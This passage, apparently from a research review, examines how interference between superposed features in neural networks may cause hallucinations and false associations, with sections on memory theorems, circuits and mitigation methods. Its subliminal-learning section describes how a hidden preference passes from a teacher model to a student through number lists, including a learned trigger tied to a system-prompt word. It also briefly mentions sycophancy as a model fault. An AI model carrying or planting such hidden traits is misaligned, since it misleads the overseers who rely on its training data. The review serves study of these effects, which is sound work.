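Guo and Li show that expressing doubt is not optimal when a model is scored by log-loss, the usual training objective, which penalizes low confidence in facts and high confidence in non-facts. The best memory gives most non-facts a score of zero, but gives the remaining fraction q the same high score it gives every fact. A threshold on the score therefore cannot remove these non-facts without also removing all the facts.

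Forgetting is worse by this measure because a memory can't distinguish forgotten facts from non-facts. Suppose the optimal memory gives every fact a confidence of 0.9, while another stores half the facts perfectly and forgets the rest. To match the first memory's average loss on facts, the second would have to give the forgotten facts a confidence of about 0.81, and so give nearly every false statement the same confidence.

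That conclusion depends heavily on the scoring rule. If the model can reject half of the facts with little penalty, then by the same theorem, with 10 bits per fact, the minimum share of non-facts it accepts falls from one in a thousand to about one in four million. Hallucination is therefore the best use of limited memory only if the model is expected to be confident about nearly every fact.

Guo and Li tested the theory on small transformers trained to recognize 15,145 random strings of letters. As predicted, some non-facts scored as high as facts. The difference between the two score distributions was about 12% larger than the theoretical minimum for the models' losses, so the models were close to optimal. They stored about two bits per parameter. Raising the weight of facts in the loss made the models accept more false strings. Guo and Li also trained the language model Qwen3.5-2B further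 on random 13-digit numbers and on real book numbers, and the results were within 14–22% of the minimum.

The experiments support the theorem in the setting it covers, a yes-or-no judgement about facts with no pattern. They don't show how many bits a commercial language model devotes to facts of a given kind, and that number determines q. The theorem also isn't evidence for interference specifically, because it would hold for a model with orthogonal features or for a compressed file.

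### The statistical account

Kalai and co-authors (2025) attribute hallucination to facts missing from the training data. As Guo and Li describe the argument, a model can't generalize to random facts it has never seen, so it has to guess. If the model is calibrated, so that its confidence matches how often it is right, it must also give some probability to plausible statements missing from its data. The argument then links generating to classifying to set a minimum error rate, since a model that can't tell true statements from false ones will sometimes produce false ones. Rare facts are the most affected because training data are most likely to omit them.

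In this account, grading is also a cause of hallucination. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing is always better than abstaining. If each wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average, and a model trained on such tests would learn to abstain.

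Guo and Li dispute how much abstention can reduce hallucination. In their setting, the model has seen every fact and could in principle reject everything else, yet it still accepts false statements because its memory is too small to record exactly which facts it has seen. Better grading can train a model to abstain when it is uncertain, but it can't help the model distinguish a false statement from a true one if the memory stores them identically. It could, however, change what the model learns to store.

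A broader argument comes from computability theory. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove that, for some possible set of correct answers, every language model answers infinitely many questions wrongly. Their result is a version of an earlier theorem by Xu and colleagues. The proof lists all computer programs and then defines correct answers that differ from each program's output infinitely often.

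This has little to do with the hallucinations people encounter, because an infinite set of questions can be extremely improbable, like the set of all questions longer than a million pages. Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough good training data and a suitable algorithm can make the probability of a hallucination as small as desired. They place no limit on the size of the model, so their result is compatible with Guo and Li's.

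### Capacity, overlap and missing information

A model can have too little capacity, use directions that overlap, or lack the necessary information, and each of these can happen without the others. Discussions of hallucination often conflate them. A Hopfield network fails because its stored patterns overlap, even while its weights still have room. A compressed list can have too little capacity without containing any directions, and a nearly empty memory can't supply information that was never stored in it.

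| | Too little capacity | Overlapping directions | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, same data | Fewer errors, since more facts fit | Fewer errors if facts overlap less | Little change for facts absent from the data |
| Rare facts | Lost first, if the model stores the most useful facts | More errors if the model stores them weakly | More errors, since the data often omit them |
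| Typical wrong answer | Any plausible one, unrelated to the cue | The answer to a question with an overlapping key, or a common answer | A common answer for that kind of question |

All of these explanations predict more errors on rare facts, so comparing error rates on rare and common facts can't distinguish between them. The overlap explanation predicts this because crosstalk does not shrink along with the signal. If training stores a rare fact at a fifth of the usual strength, a fifth as much crosstalk is enough to hide it.

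Varying model size is more informative. If researchers enlarge a model but keep its training data the same, errors caused by missing information should remain. A drop in errors would suggest that limited capacity or overlap between features had caused some of them. It wouldn't show which, since larger models usually have both more parameters and more dimensions.

Missing information is unlikely to fully explain hallucination. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, report that models often confuse two similar scientists even when they can correctly answer separate questions about the facts that distinguish them. Hu and colleagues attribute this to associations that are common in the training data. Their theory doesn't involve overlapping directions, so these errors aren't direct evidence for interference.

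The best way to test for interference is to look at which wrong answers a model gives. Researchers could invent people with random names and biographies, so that similar names would not imply similar lives, and train a model on every fact equally often. If the model still made errors, they could check whether it gave people the birthplaces of others whose keys overlapped with theirs. Capacity alone gives no reason to expect that pattern. To test whether the overlap causes the errors, they could then reassign the keys, keeping the number of parameters and facts the same, and see whether the errors changed to match the new overlaps.

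## Hallucinations and false associations observed in language models

Memory theory explains how interference could cause errors in a language model. To show that it does, researchers need to find overlapping features inside a real model and link the overlap to particular wrong outputs, but most studies have done only one of these.

### Word pairs that share neurons

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) presented some of the earliest evidence that language models use superposition. They studied seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each property of the text, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect the property from the activity of a few neurons.

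Their clearest case involved 21 word pairs such as "social security", whose words mean something different when they appear apart. Many single neurons seemed to detect one pair almost perfectly. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. Three neurons in one layer all responded to "social security" but shared few other triggers, so their summed activity separated that phrase almost perfectly from everything else.

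This works because neurons that are poor detectors individually can be precise in combination. If three neurons each responded to a random 1% of phrases, for example, only about one phrase in a million would activate all three.

Word pairs are an easy case for superposition. Only one pair can end at a given position in the text, so only one of these features is active at a time, and crosstalk from several of them can't add up. The result is therefore good evidence that superposition can work, but not that it causes errors.

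Gurnee and colleagues also point out several limits. A probe shows that information is present in the neurons, not that the model uses it. A feature that needs three neurons may combine three simpler properties, such as "living", "female" and "soccer player", without any superposition. All seven models belong to one family and were trained on the same data.

The weights provide some independent support. In roughly the first quarter of the layers, neurons tend to combine large input weights with strongly negative biases, as they would if they were filtering out crosstalk. Some neurons in the middle layers seem dedicated to a single property, such as French text, so the amount of superposition may vary considerably between layers.

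### Side effects that follow meaning

*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* measures overlap directly and tests its effect on a model's answers. The main experiments used Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters gave similar but somewhat weaker results.

The researchers chose 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise. To get a direction for each scale, they took ten pairs of opposites, subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair, and averaged the differences. The vectors came from the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors at the model's input.

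Many pairs of directions were nearly orthogonal, with cosines below 0.05, but many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03, and these models have more dimensions than that. The cosines also correlated with human judgments from a survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated words on the same scales. The correlation between the cosine of two directions and how closely people's ratings on the two scales agreed was 0.76.

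They then moved a word's vector along one scale by 35% of its length, restored the original length and asked the model about the word on a different scale. Moving "winter" toward "beautiful", for example, made the model more likely to associate it with "kind". This side effect grew roughly in proportion to the cosine between the scales. For the most closely aligned scales in the smallest model, it averaged ten percentage points.

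Some of this follows from the algebra. If two directions have a cosine of 0.3, moving a vector by 0.35 of its length along one also moves it by about 0.1 along the other. The experiment also shows that the later layers don't cancel this shift before it reaches the answer. It doesn't show that the model makes such errors on its own, because the researchers had altered its input. The changed answer isn't clearly an error either, since people tend to link these qualities too.

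The pattern of these overlaps suggests that they encode how meanings relate. When the researchers applied a transformation that removes variation shared between directions, the model's match with human ratings fell by about 20%. Lack of space is not an obvious cause, because 28 directions could easily be orthogonal in more than 1,000 dimensions, although the model has many other features to store.

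### Overlap that helps

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* offers a reason why training would produce such overlaps. The researchers trained the small autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues on text, using 10,000 common words as features. Each input recorded which of these words appeared in a passage. Before the ReLU, the model's value for word i is the word's own signal, |w_i|² a_i, plus a bias and crosstalk from the other words.

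Random crosstalk does not depend on whether word i is present. But words in real text occur together, so a model can arrange their directions to make the crosstalk larger when word i is present. In the ideal case, where the passages vary along at most m directions and the readout is linear, the crosstalk equals (1 − |w_i|²) a_i, with each word's value measured from its average. A word whose direction has a squared length of 0.3 then supplies 30% of its own value, and the other words supply the rest.

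Similarly, the trained model relied on context to reconstruct words related to the Beatles. In ordinary passages, it explained more than half of the variance of "Beatles" and of the band members' surnames, but it recovered almost nothing when one of these words was the only word in the input. Context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles". "December" also helped the model reconstruct "Christmas", while the contributions of all twelve months together nearly cancelled out.

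This arrangement also needs smaller weights. If the model gives every word a direction of length one, the squared lengths add up to n, the number of words, compared with only m in the ideal case above. Weight decay therefore favours helpful overlap, and the researchers found more of this overlap in models trained with weight decay or with very narrow layers.

The arrangement carries a risk when a passage contains the words that usually appear with a given word, but not the word itself. The researchers found that the bias and the ReLU suppressed false positives for "Beatles" in such passages, but this suppression has a limit. Adding word i to an otherwise identical passage raises the model's value for that word before the ReLU by only |w_i|², and the ReLU can't enlarge the difference. If |w_i|² is 0.3 and the model outputs 0.8 for the word in a passage that contains it, the model must still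 output at least 0.5 when the word is deleted. The overlap that causes this false association comes from a correlation in the data.

Unlike random crosstalk, such errors link things that often occur together and don't average out over many features, and removing the overlap behind them also removes useful evidence. The errors will therefore look just like those caused by training frequency. In this autoencoder, frequent pairings in the text determine the overlaps, and the overlaps produce the output, so the two explanations describe the same process. Whether language models work the same way is less certain, although the autoencoder did reproduce two patterns known from them, clusters of related words and months arranged in a circle.

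### Numbers that make a model like owls

A link between two *unrelated* things would be better evidence that lack of space causes interference, because no correlation in the data would explain it. Subliminal learning seemed to provide an example. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a "teacher" model told to love owls can pass this preference on to a "student" model fine-tuned only on lists of numbers that the teacher wrote.

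*It's Owl in the Numbers*, by Zur, Loftus and colleagues, proposed an explanation they call token entanglement. The output layer has more tokens than dimensions, so some token directions have to overlap. Suppose "owl" and "087" overlap. A teacher that gives "owl" a higher score also gives "087" a higher score, so it writes "087" slightly more often. When the student learns to write "087" more often, its score for "owl" rises too.

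Researchers told Qwen-2.5 7B to love owls, asked for its favourite animal and noted which number had the highest probability among the possible answers. Then they reversed the prompt. When they told the model to love the number 087, the probability of "owl" rose from 1% to put it among the five most likely answers. Telling the model to love the number 23 raised "cat" from 1% to 90%. A prompt like this works somewhat like an adversarial example, since an apparently irrelevant detail changes the answer.

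The reversed prompts worked for 12 of 18 animals, and for most animals the linked numbers were unusually common in the teachers' lists. In a separate test with GPT-4.1 nano, Zur and colleagues left improbable tokens out of the teacher's lists. The success rate for owls fell from 60% to about 28%, so improbable tokens seem to carry only part of the preference.

These results establish a link in the model's behaviour, but the overlap is inferred from the size of the output layer, since Zur and colleagues didn't report the angle between the directions for "owl" and "087". The layer's size also gives little reason to expect a strong link between any particular pair of tokens, because random directions in 3,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.02. Moving the hidden state along the number's direction far enough to raise the animal's score by 1 would therefore raise the number's own score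 by about 50. Yet the model answered "cat", not "23". Simple leakage at the output layer can't explain this, so earlier layers must turn the number in the prompt into a preference for the animal.

### Measuring and changing the overlap

Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, measured the missing angles in two Llama 3.1 models, using 18 animals and 1,110 number tokens. If overlap in the output layer explained the link, numbers with directions closer to an animal's should promote that animal more. They did, but the average correlation was only 0.19 in the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.11 in the 70-billion-parameter model, which corresponds to about 4% and 1% of the variation.

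Velmurugan also copied the hidden state at the answer position from one number prompt into another. When the state was copied halfway through the larger model's layers, the final answer depended mostly on it, with a coefficient of 0.77 on a scale where 1 means complete control, so most of the link between animals and numbers exists well before that model's output layer. In the smaller model, the coefficient was 0.04. Two small Qwen3 models, which split numbers into separate digits, showed no positive link.

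*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. The researchers gave a teacher a hidden preference for one token and trained a student on its outputs. They then replaced only the vector that the student used to score that token. When the new vector was orthogonal to those of the token's neighbours (the tokens with the most similar output vectors), the preference disappeared. Across 27 replacement vectors, training raised the token's score more when the new vector overlapped more with the neighbours' vectors (rank correlation 0.73).

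This is good evidence that overlap at the output layer can carry a hidden preference. But in the version with lists of numbers, the preferred token was a digit, and 36 of its 40 nearest neighbours were other numbers. A preference leaking between such closely related tokens is much less surprising than one leaking from numbers to owls. Some of the result also follows from algebra, because a vector orthogonal to the neighbours is unaffected by anything the student learned along their directions.

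### Why fixed overlap is not enough

Other experiments suggest that subliminal learning doesn't need general entanglement between tokens. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* traces the transfer to a small set of "divergence tokens", the places in the lists where teachers with different preferences would have written different tokens.

The fine-tuning method also matters. Many of the experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds a small trainable correction to each weight matrix. A correction of rank r can change a layer's output along only r independent directions. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, varied the rank in Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the share of answers that mentioned wolves after the model was fine-tuned on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Before fine-tuning,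 the share was 8.9%.

| Rank of the correction | Same system prompt as in training | Empty system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% |
| 64 | 46.3% | 12.8% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% |

The effect peaks at a moderate rank, and it disappeared when Nief and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights. Fully fine-tuned students start with the same token directions as the others, so the overlaps already in the model can't explain the effect on their own. Nief and colleagues suggest that, at some ranks, the model learns an entangled way of reproducing the teacher's numbers. This could still be interference between changes that have to share a few directions during fine-tuning, rather than between features the model had already stored.

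The right-hand column is further evidence against token entanglement. A fixed link between number and animal tokens should also work without the system prompt, but the preference nearly vanished when the prompt was empty. The original prompt identifies the model as Qwen. Activating the correction only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect for cats and eagles, so the model seems to have learned a trigger.

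Conditions other than low rank can also produce the transfer. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found that explicit penalties on the fine-tuned model can induce it and that more data strengthens it. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports reliable transfer without low-rank adaptation when researchers give the teacher its preference by steering its activations instead of prompting it. The strength of the teacher's signal and the limits on how the student can change seem to matter more than the original geometry of the output layer. Token overlap is therefore one possible channel for subliminal learning, but probably not its main cause.

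### Trigger phrases and training frequency

Studies of hallucination more often start with a wrong answer and work back to its cause. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, look for the words in a prompt that trigger the answer. In one example, a model has to continue a text about a successful singer from New York who never watched *The Lion King* and whose name begins with "El". Elvis Crespo would fit, but the model names Elton John, who wrote songs for the film and was not born in New York.

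The words that trigger an answer don't have to be next to each other, so Sun and colleagues call them a subsequence. They measure the association between a subsequence s and an output o as

Ψ(o, s) = log [P(o | s) / P(o)]

where P(o | s) is the probability of the output when the prompt contains s, and P(o) is its probability over all prompts. If the subsequences act independently, their associations add up. The model then hallucinates when the total for a wrong answer exceeds the total for the right one.

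To find the trigger, they generated 512 variations of each prompt and searched for the subsequence most strongly associated with the wrong answer. They then kept half of the prompt's tokens, filled the gaps with random tokens or text from another model, and checked whether the same hallucination came back. It came back 46.5% of the time in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and 42.5% of the time in Olmo-7B, averaged over seven kinds of task. The best competing methods for choosing the tokens reached 19.8% and 27.5%. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because only the new method searches for almost exactly what the test measures.

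Olmo-7B's training corpus of about 400 million documents is public, so Sun and colleagues could check where the associations came from. For each trigger, they calculated how often documents that contained it also contained the hallucinated words. This frequency correlated with how often the trigger reproduced the error (correlation of 0.72), accounting for about half of the variation.

Training frequency explains these results best. The study's theory assumes that different subsequences have nearly orthogonal representations, so the model can give a wrong answer without interference. But the researchers didn't measure how much the representations overlap, and half of the variation remains unexplained, though some of it is probably noise. One could look for interference in the rest by selecting triggers that reliably produce a wrong answer but rarely occur with it in the corpus. If interference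 is responsible, the model's representations of these triggers should overlap with those of phrases that do occur with the answer.

Even this test doesn't fully isolate the effect of the overlap, because the overlap itself may reflect the training data. Researchers would have to change the overlap to show that it causes the error.

### Missing facts and misapplied facts

A model that hallucinates may lack the relevant fact or may fail to use it. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, classify hallucinations by rewording the question. They call an error a semantic illusion if some rewording produces the right answer, and a confabulation if none does and the model never expresses doubt.

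The name "semantic illusion" comes from a psychology experiment. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark often answer "two", although they know that it was Noah. The question is so close to a familiar one that they overlook the wrong name.

Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions, varying the wording, the instructions and the randomness of the output. The table shows how they classified the wrong answers when they used ten rewordings.

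| | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions ask only for an answer | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| One instruction also allows "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

Seven methods that detect hallucinations by estimating uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only about 4% of the confabulations. This suggests that missing information can't explain most of these models' errors.

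The share of semantic illusions may be overestimated, however, because a model can also guess correctly. If a question has ten equally plausible answers, ten independent guesses include the right one 65% of the time. Repeated answers from one model are far from independent, so the real figure would be lower. But for the typical semantic illusion, only 17% of the rewordings produced the correct answer in Gemma and 13% in Llama, about the success rate of a guess among six to eight options. Kim and colleagues show that their labels are stable across different test settings, but this doesn't rule out guessing. A stricter test would require correct answers to several rewordings.

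Interference could produce either kind of error. Rewording a question activates different features and so changes the crosstalk, which means the model may answer correctly under one wording but not another. Crosstalk could also obscure a weakly stored fact under every wording, and the test would then classify the error as a confabulation. Because the classification uses only the model's answers, it can't distinguish interference from a misleading association when rewording helps, or from a missing fact when it doesn't. A misleading association is the simpler explanation for most semantic illusions, given how well training frequency predicted the errors in Olmo-7B.

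To test whether interference caused an error, researchers could compare a wording of a question that the model answers correctly with one that it answers incorrectly, and measure how much each active feature contributes to the wrong answer through overlap with other features. If interference is the cause, removing only the contributions that come from overlap should make the model answer the second wording correctly.

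### A familiarity signal that misfires

Missing facts and misleading associations don't explain why a model answers a question when it could say that it doesn't know. In 2025, Anthropic researchers described a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that helps explain this. By default, certain features lead the model to decline a question about a person or thing. When the model recognizes the name, "known entity" features suppress the features for declining, and the model answers. If the name is familiar but the model doesn't know the particular fact, this suppression can still happen, and the model hallucinates an answer. The researchers also caused this error deliberately by activating the "known entity" features for a name the model didn't know.

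A faulty circuit explains this result better than interference or training frequency does. The circuit switches off refusal when a person's name is familiar, even if the model can't recall the requested fact, and it would fail in the same way if every feature had its own orthogonal direction. Training frequency probably influences which names become familiar, but it doesn't explain why familiarity switches off refusal. The circuit also doesn't explain which wrong answer the model gives, which could still depend on a common association or crosstalk between stored facts.

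In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for such faults more broadly. They used sparse autoencoders to estimate the features of several models and sorted those of Gemma 2 2B into 270 groups by the tasks that activated them. They report that hallucination, bias, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and failures to refuse each correspond to a distinct pattern of disruption among the groups. These distinct patterns fit several separate faults better than one general cause, although interference between features could in principle disturb different groups in different ways.

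Interference could still make the familiarity signal wrong in a second way. If an invented name activates features that overlap with the known-entity direction, the model may treat the name as familiar. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving a model thousands of invented names, measuring how far each one's activation vector extends along the known-entity direction, and checking whether the names with the highest values receive the most made-up answers. They would then need to trace those high values to overlapping features, because an invented name may also seem familiar if it closely resembles a real one. Finally, they could remove only the overlapping part and see whether the model goes back to saying that it doesn't know.

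## Attempts to reduce interference and their effect on reliability

If interference makes networks unreliable, reducing it should make them more reliable. Researchers have tried to reduce it by adding neurons, penalizing overlap between features, training networks with fewer connections, and removing unwanted features from trained models. The results are hard to compare because one study measured accuracy, another measured the precision of edits, and a third measured resistance to wrong labels.

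### More neurons with the same number of weights

The obvious remedy for having too many features in too few dimensions is a wider layer. But a wider layer normally has more weights, and any improvement could come from those. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, kept the number of non-zero weights fixed by splitting neurons:

1. They trained a small network until it had almost stopped improving.
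2. They replaced each hidden neuron with α copies and divided its incoming connections among them, so that each connection survived in only one copy.
3. They gave every copy the original bias and outgoing weights. This added some weights, so they deleted the smallest ones until the total was back to its old value.
4. They trained the split network further and gave the unsplit one the same extra training.

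The researchers' test task has 32 inputs in eight groups of four, called clauses. The right answer is "true" if all four inputs of at least one clause are on, and half of the examples meet this condition. An unsplit network with eight neurons reached 78.7% accuracy. Splitting each neuron in two raised this to 99.4% when the researchers kept the inputs of each clause together, and to 88.7% when they divided the inputs at random.

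The informed split gives away part of the answer, since it tells the network which inputs belong together. The random split is the fairer test of whether reducing interference helps. Kong and colleagues explain its success by counting collisions, which are cases where one neuron receives all the inputs of two different clauses. In the unsplit network, every neuron receives everything, so every neuron has a collision for every pair of clauses. After a random split, a copy keeps each input with probability 1/α. If a clause has c inputs, the copy keeps all 2c inputs of two clauses with a probability of about α^(−2c). There are α times as many neurons, so the number of collisions falls to a fraction

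α × α^(−2c) = α^(−(2c−1))

of its former value. For clauses of four inputs and neurons split in two, that is 1/128.

This count overstates the improvement, because a neuron that receives four inputs of one clause and three of another still mixes them. It also fits the eight-neuron example poorly. A single neuron can compute a clause only if it receives all of the clause's inputs, and the proof guarantees such a neuron for every clause with 95% probability only when there are at least about 41 original neurons. With eight, a random split leaves on average more than three of the eight clauses without one. The network presumably combined several partial detectors, which the argument doesn't describe.

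Both kinds of split reduced overlap between features. In a separate set of runs with eight clauses, the features' total capacity (the sum of the share of a dimension that each has to itself) rose from 3.9 to 7.0 with informed splits and to 6.8 with random ones. Informed splits were consistently more accurate despite this similar reduction in overlap, so their advantage must come mostly from grouping the right inputs.

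### Results on images

Kong and colleagues then split classifiers that use CLIP's outputs to label images. The table gives their results for CIFAR-100. In the control, they gave the copies as many connections as in the random split but chose each copy's connections independently, so some inputs went to several copies and others to none.

| Neurons before splitting | Unsplit | Control | Random split |
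|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7% | 51.0% | 50.9% |
| 8 | 57.8% | 64.8% | 65.8% |
| 16 | 69.7% | 71.8% | 72.8% |
| 32 | 76.4% | 76.0% | 77.1% |
| 128 | 79.2% | 79.1% | 79.4% |

The gains are large in very narrow layers and close to zero in wide ones. The same pattern appeared with clothing pictures and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. On the full ImageNet, with a five-layer classifier, the gain was at most 1.3 percentage points.

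Kong and colleagues conclude that the gains come from dividing the connections without overlap, not just from the added neurons. The control only partly supports this, because it matches the random split with four neurons and achieves seven of the eight points gained with eight. It also doesn't separate the effect of extra neurons from that of fewer collisions, because their collision argument assumes independently chosen connections and so applies to the control too.

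The experiments measured accuracy only on ordinary inputs and did not include attacks on the networks. The clearest prediction of the interference account concerns such attacks. If a layer becomes four times as wide and still represents the same evenly spread features, the factor √(n/m) by which overlap magnifies an attack should halve. Accuracy on ordinary inputs is a poor substitute for this test, since splitting a wide layer could still help against attacks after it has stopped improving accuracy. Attacking the existing split and unsplit classifiers with equal attack budgets would take little computation.

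### Penalizing overlap in a language model

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, reduced overlap inside Gemma 2 2B, a language model with 26 layers. They started with a sparse autoencoder that had 65,536 feature directions for a layer of 2,304 dimensions, and trained it further to minimize

reconstruction error + λ Σ_{i<j} (w_i · w_j)²

where a larger λ penalizes overlap more heavily. They then froze the directions and placed the autoencoder after layer 13, so that everything the later layers receive passes through it. Finally, they fine-tuned the rest of the model on mathematics problems with low-rank adaptation. The penalized directions are therefore the ones the model actually uses at that layer, which avoids much of the usual doubt about whether an autoencoder's features belong to the model.

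No penalty can make 65,536 directions orthogonal in 2,304 dimensions. Even when they are spread as evenly as possible, the squared overlaps of one direction with all the others add up to 65,536/2,304 − 1, or about 27. Changing one feature by δ therefore changes the linear readouts of the others by a vector of length about 5.2δ. The model still works despite this because the autoencoder keeps only the 20 strongest features at each position and sets the rest to zero.

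Measured overlap fell with each increase in λ. To test whether edits became more precise, the researchers found 12 features for male first names and replaced one name's feature with another's while the model solved a word problem. Across 3,960 swaps, the new name appeared in the solution 62.2% of the time without a penalty and 74.9% with the strongest one. Accuracy on a standard set of word problems did not change significantly.

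Lower overlap evidently doesn't guarantee cleaner edits. Overlap fell steadily as the penalty increased, but side effects first grew and then shrank. One measure of side effects is how much of the original solution's wording survives, in order, after the swap. It was 0.763 without a penalty, 0.746 and 0.730 with the two weaker penalties, and 0.773 with the strongest. A second measure, based on which features became active, also got worse at the weaker penalties and slightly better at the strongest. Miller and colleagues treat the middle settings as inconclusive.

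The two rounds of training took about 24 hours on four large GPUs, for one layer of a small model and one kind of task. Accuracy was unchanged, so the penalty itself did little harm. But the comparison model also had an autoencoder, so the result doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by forcing a model through one. The test was also fairly easy, since changing a person's name shouldn't affect the arithmetic.

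Miller and colleagues leave open whether the penalty makes the model harder to attack. Comparing penalized and unpenalized copies on the invented-biography test described earlier could also show whether less overlap means fewer hallucinations.

### Sparse weights and single-meaning features

Another approach is to train a network from the start with most of its weights fixed at zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compares such language models with dense ones that predict text about equally well. On a set of simple tasks, the part of the network needed for each task was about 16 times smaller in the sparse models. Deleting that part severely damaged performance, so the models relied on it. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial share of the remaining weights one by one,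 which is not true of dense models.

Sparsity reduces capability. *Individual Parameters* describes the sparse models as having only "some language modeling capability", and a comparison at equal performance does not show how much more training or width a sparse model needs to reach that performance.

Sparse weights can also concentrate overlap in fewer pairs of features without lowering the average squared overlap. Suppose each feature direction in a layer of 1,000 dimensions uses only ten randomly chosen neurons, with equal strength. About 90% of pairs then share no neuron and have zero overlap. Most of the remaining pairs share one neuron and have an overlap of 0.1 in size, about three times the typical overlap of dense random directions. The average squared overlap is 1/1,000 in both cases. The sparse network is much easier to interpret, but an attacker who can change every feature gains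 about as much as with dense directions.

*Beyond Interpretability* (2024) comes closer to measuring reliability by comparing ordinary image features with features trained to each have a single meaning. When the researchers fine-tuned on small parts of a 100-class ImageNet subset, the single-meaning features gave lower accuracy on the training images but higher on new ones. When they gave some training images random wrong labels, the improvement reached 11.9%.

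These results could reflect a general restraint on fitting, because a network that fits its training set less closely will usually perform better with little data and bad labels, whatever its features look like. They may also have little to do with interference, since single-meaning neurons are not the same as orthogonal features. There may still be an indirect link to attacks, because Nakkiran's network became fragile by memorizing wrong labels, and features that make such labels harder to memorize might prevent that kind of fragility.

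### Removing a false cue after training

Researchers can also delete the features behind a particular error without changing the network's geometry. Marks, Rager and colleagues introduced one such method, SHIFT, in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly.

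To apply SHIFT, the researchers used sparse autoencoders to find the 67 features that contributed most to the classifier's decisions. A person looked at the text that activated each feature and judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession. The researchers set those 55 to zero and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's output matched the gender of the professor or nurse, so 50% means it ignores gender.

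| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT and further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT achieved this improvement without any examples of male nurses or female professors. A later version of the study added Gemma 2 2B, where accuracy on the worst group rose from 18.2% to 50.0%, which is only chance level. Removing random features brought no gain, so the improvement depended on which features were removed.

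*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that the improvement from SHIFT depends on features tied to individual tokens. If those tokens are mostly words such as "she", deleting them from the biographies would be a useful comparison. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports a further 1.7% gain in profession accuracy with an autoencoder specialized for rare concepts.

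### Why this doesn't implicate superposition

The classifier falsely associated gender with profession, and removing features corrected the error. But the correlation in the training data is enough to explain the error, even if the features don't overlap. Suppose gender and profession had orthogonal directions, and both had a value of +1 for a male professor and −1 for a female nurse. The two values are always equal in training, so the classifier can put its weight on either. If the gender signal is stronger, the classifier gives gender more weight and labels a male nurse a professor.

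The last row of the table is further evidence against overlap as the cause. A classifier trained on balanced data was almost unaffected by gender and still recognized professions well. Pythia's activations therefore already allowed a classifier to read professions with little interference from gender. The original classifier didn't learn such a readout because its training data didn't favor one.

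The comparison with neurons shows that gender information was spread over many neurons that also carried other information. Either superposition or a rotation of orthogonal features would produce this pattern. At most, superposition made the false cue harder to remove.

*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) reports that, in a larger model, Gemma 2 9B, removing selected autoencoder features reduced stereotyped associations without harming the model's ability to recognize demographic groups. If recognition and stereotyping were inseparable because their directions overlapped, removing one should have damaged the other. That they could be separated suggests that the model learned the stereotypes from its data, although some overlap may remain.

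### What superposition buys

Removing superposition altogether would probably make language models worse. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) argues that superposition explains much of why larger models perform better.

One study used nearly the same autoencoder as Elhage and colleagues, with features that differ in how often they occur. On the same data, penalizing large weights produced little superposition, while pushing every feature's vector toward length one produced a lot. A model with little superposition represents only the most common features, and its loss comes from the ones it leaves out. When superposition is strong, the model represents nearly all the features, and its loss comes from the squared overlaps between their vectors, which are typically about 1/m, where m is the model's width. At the same width, models with more superposition had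 lower loss.

They found a similar pattern in four families of language models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Treating each token as a feature, they measured the squared overlaps in the output layer, which fell roughly as 1/m. They then fitted the models' loss with

loss = C/m^a + L₀

where C is a constant and L₀ is the part that doesn't depend on model size. The best value of a was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the 1 that their theory predicts.

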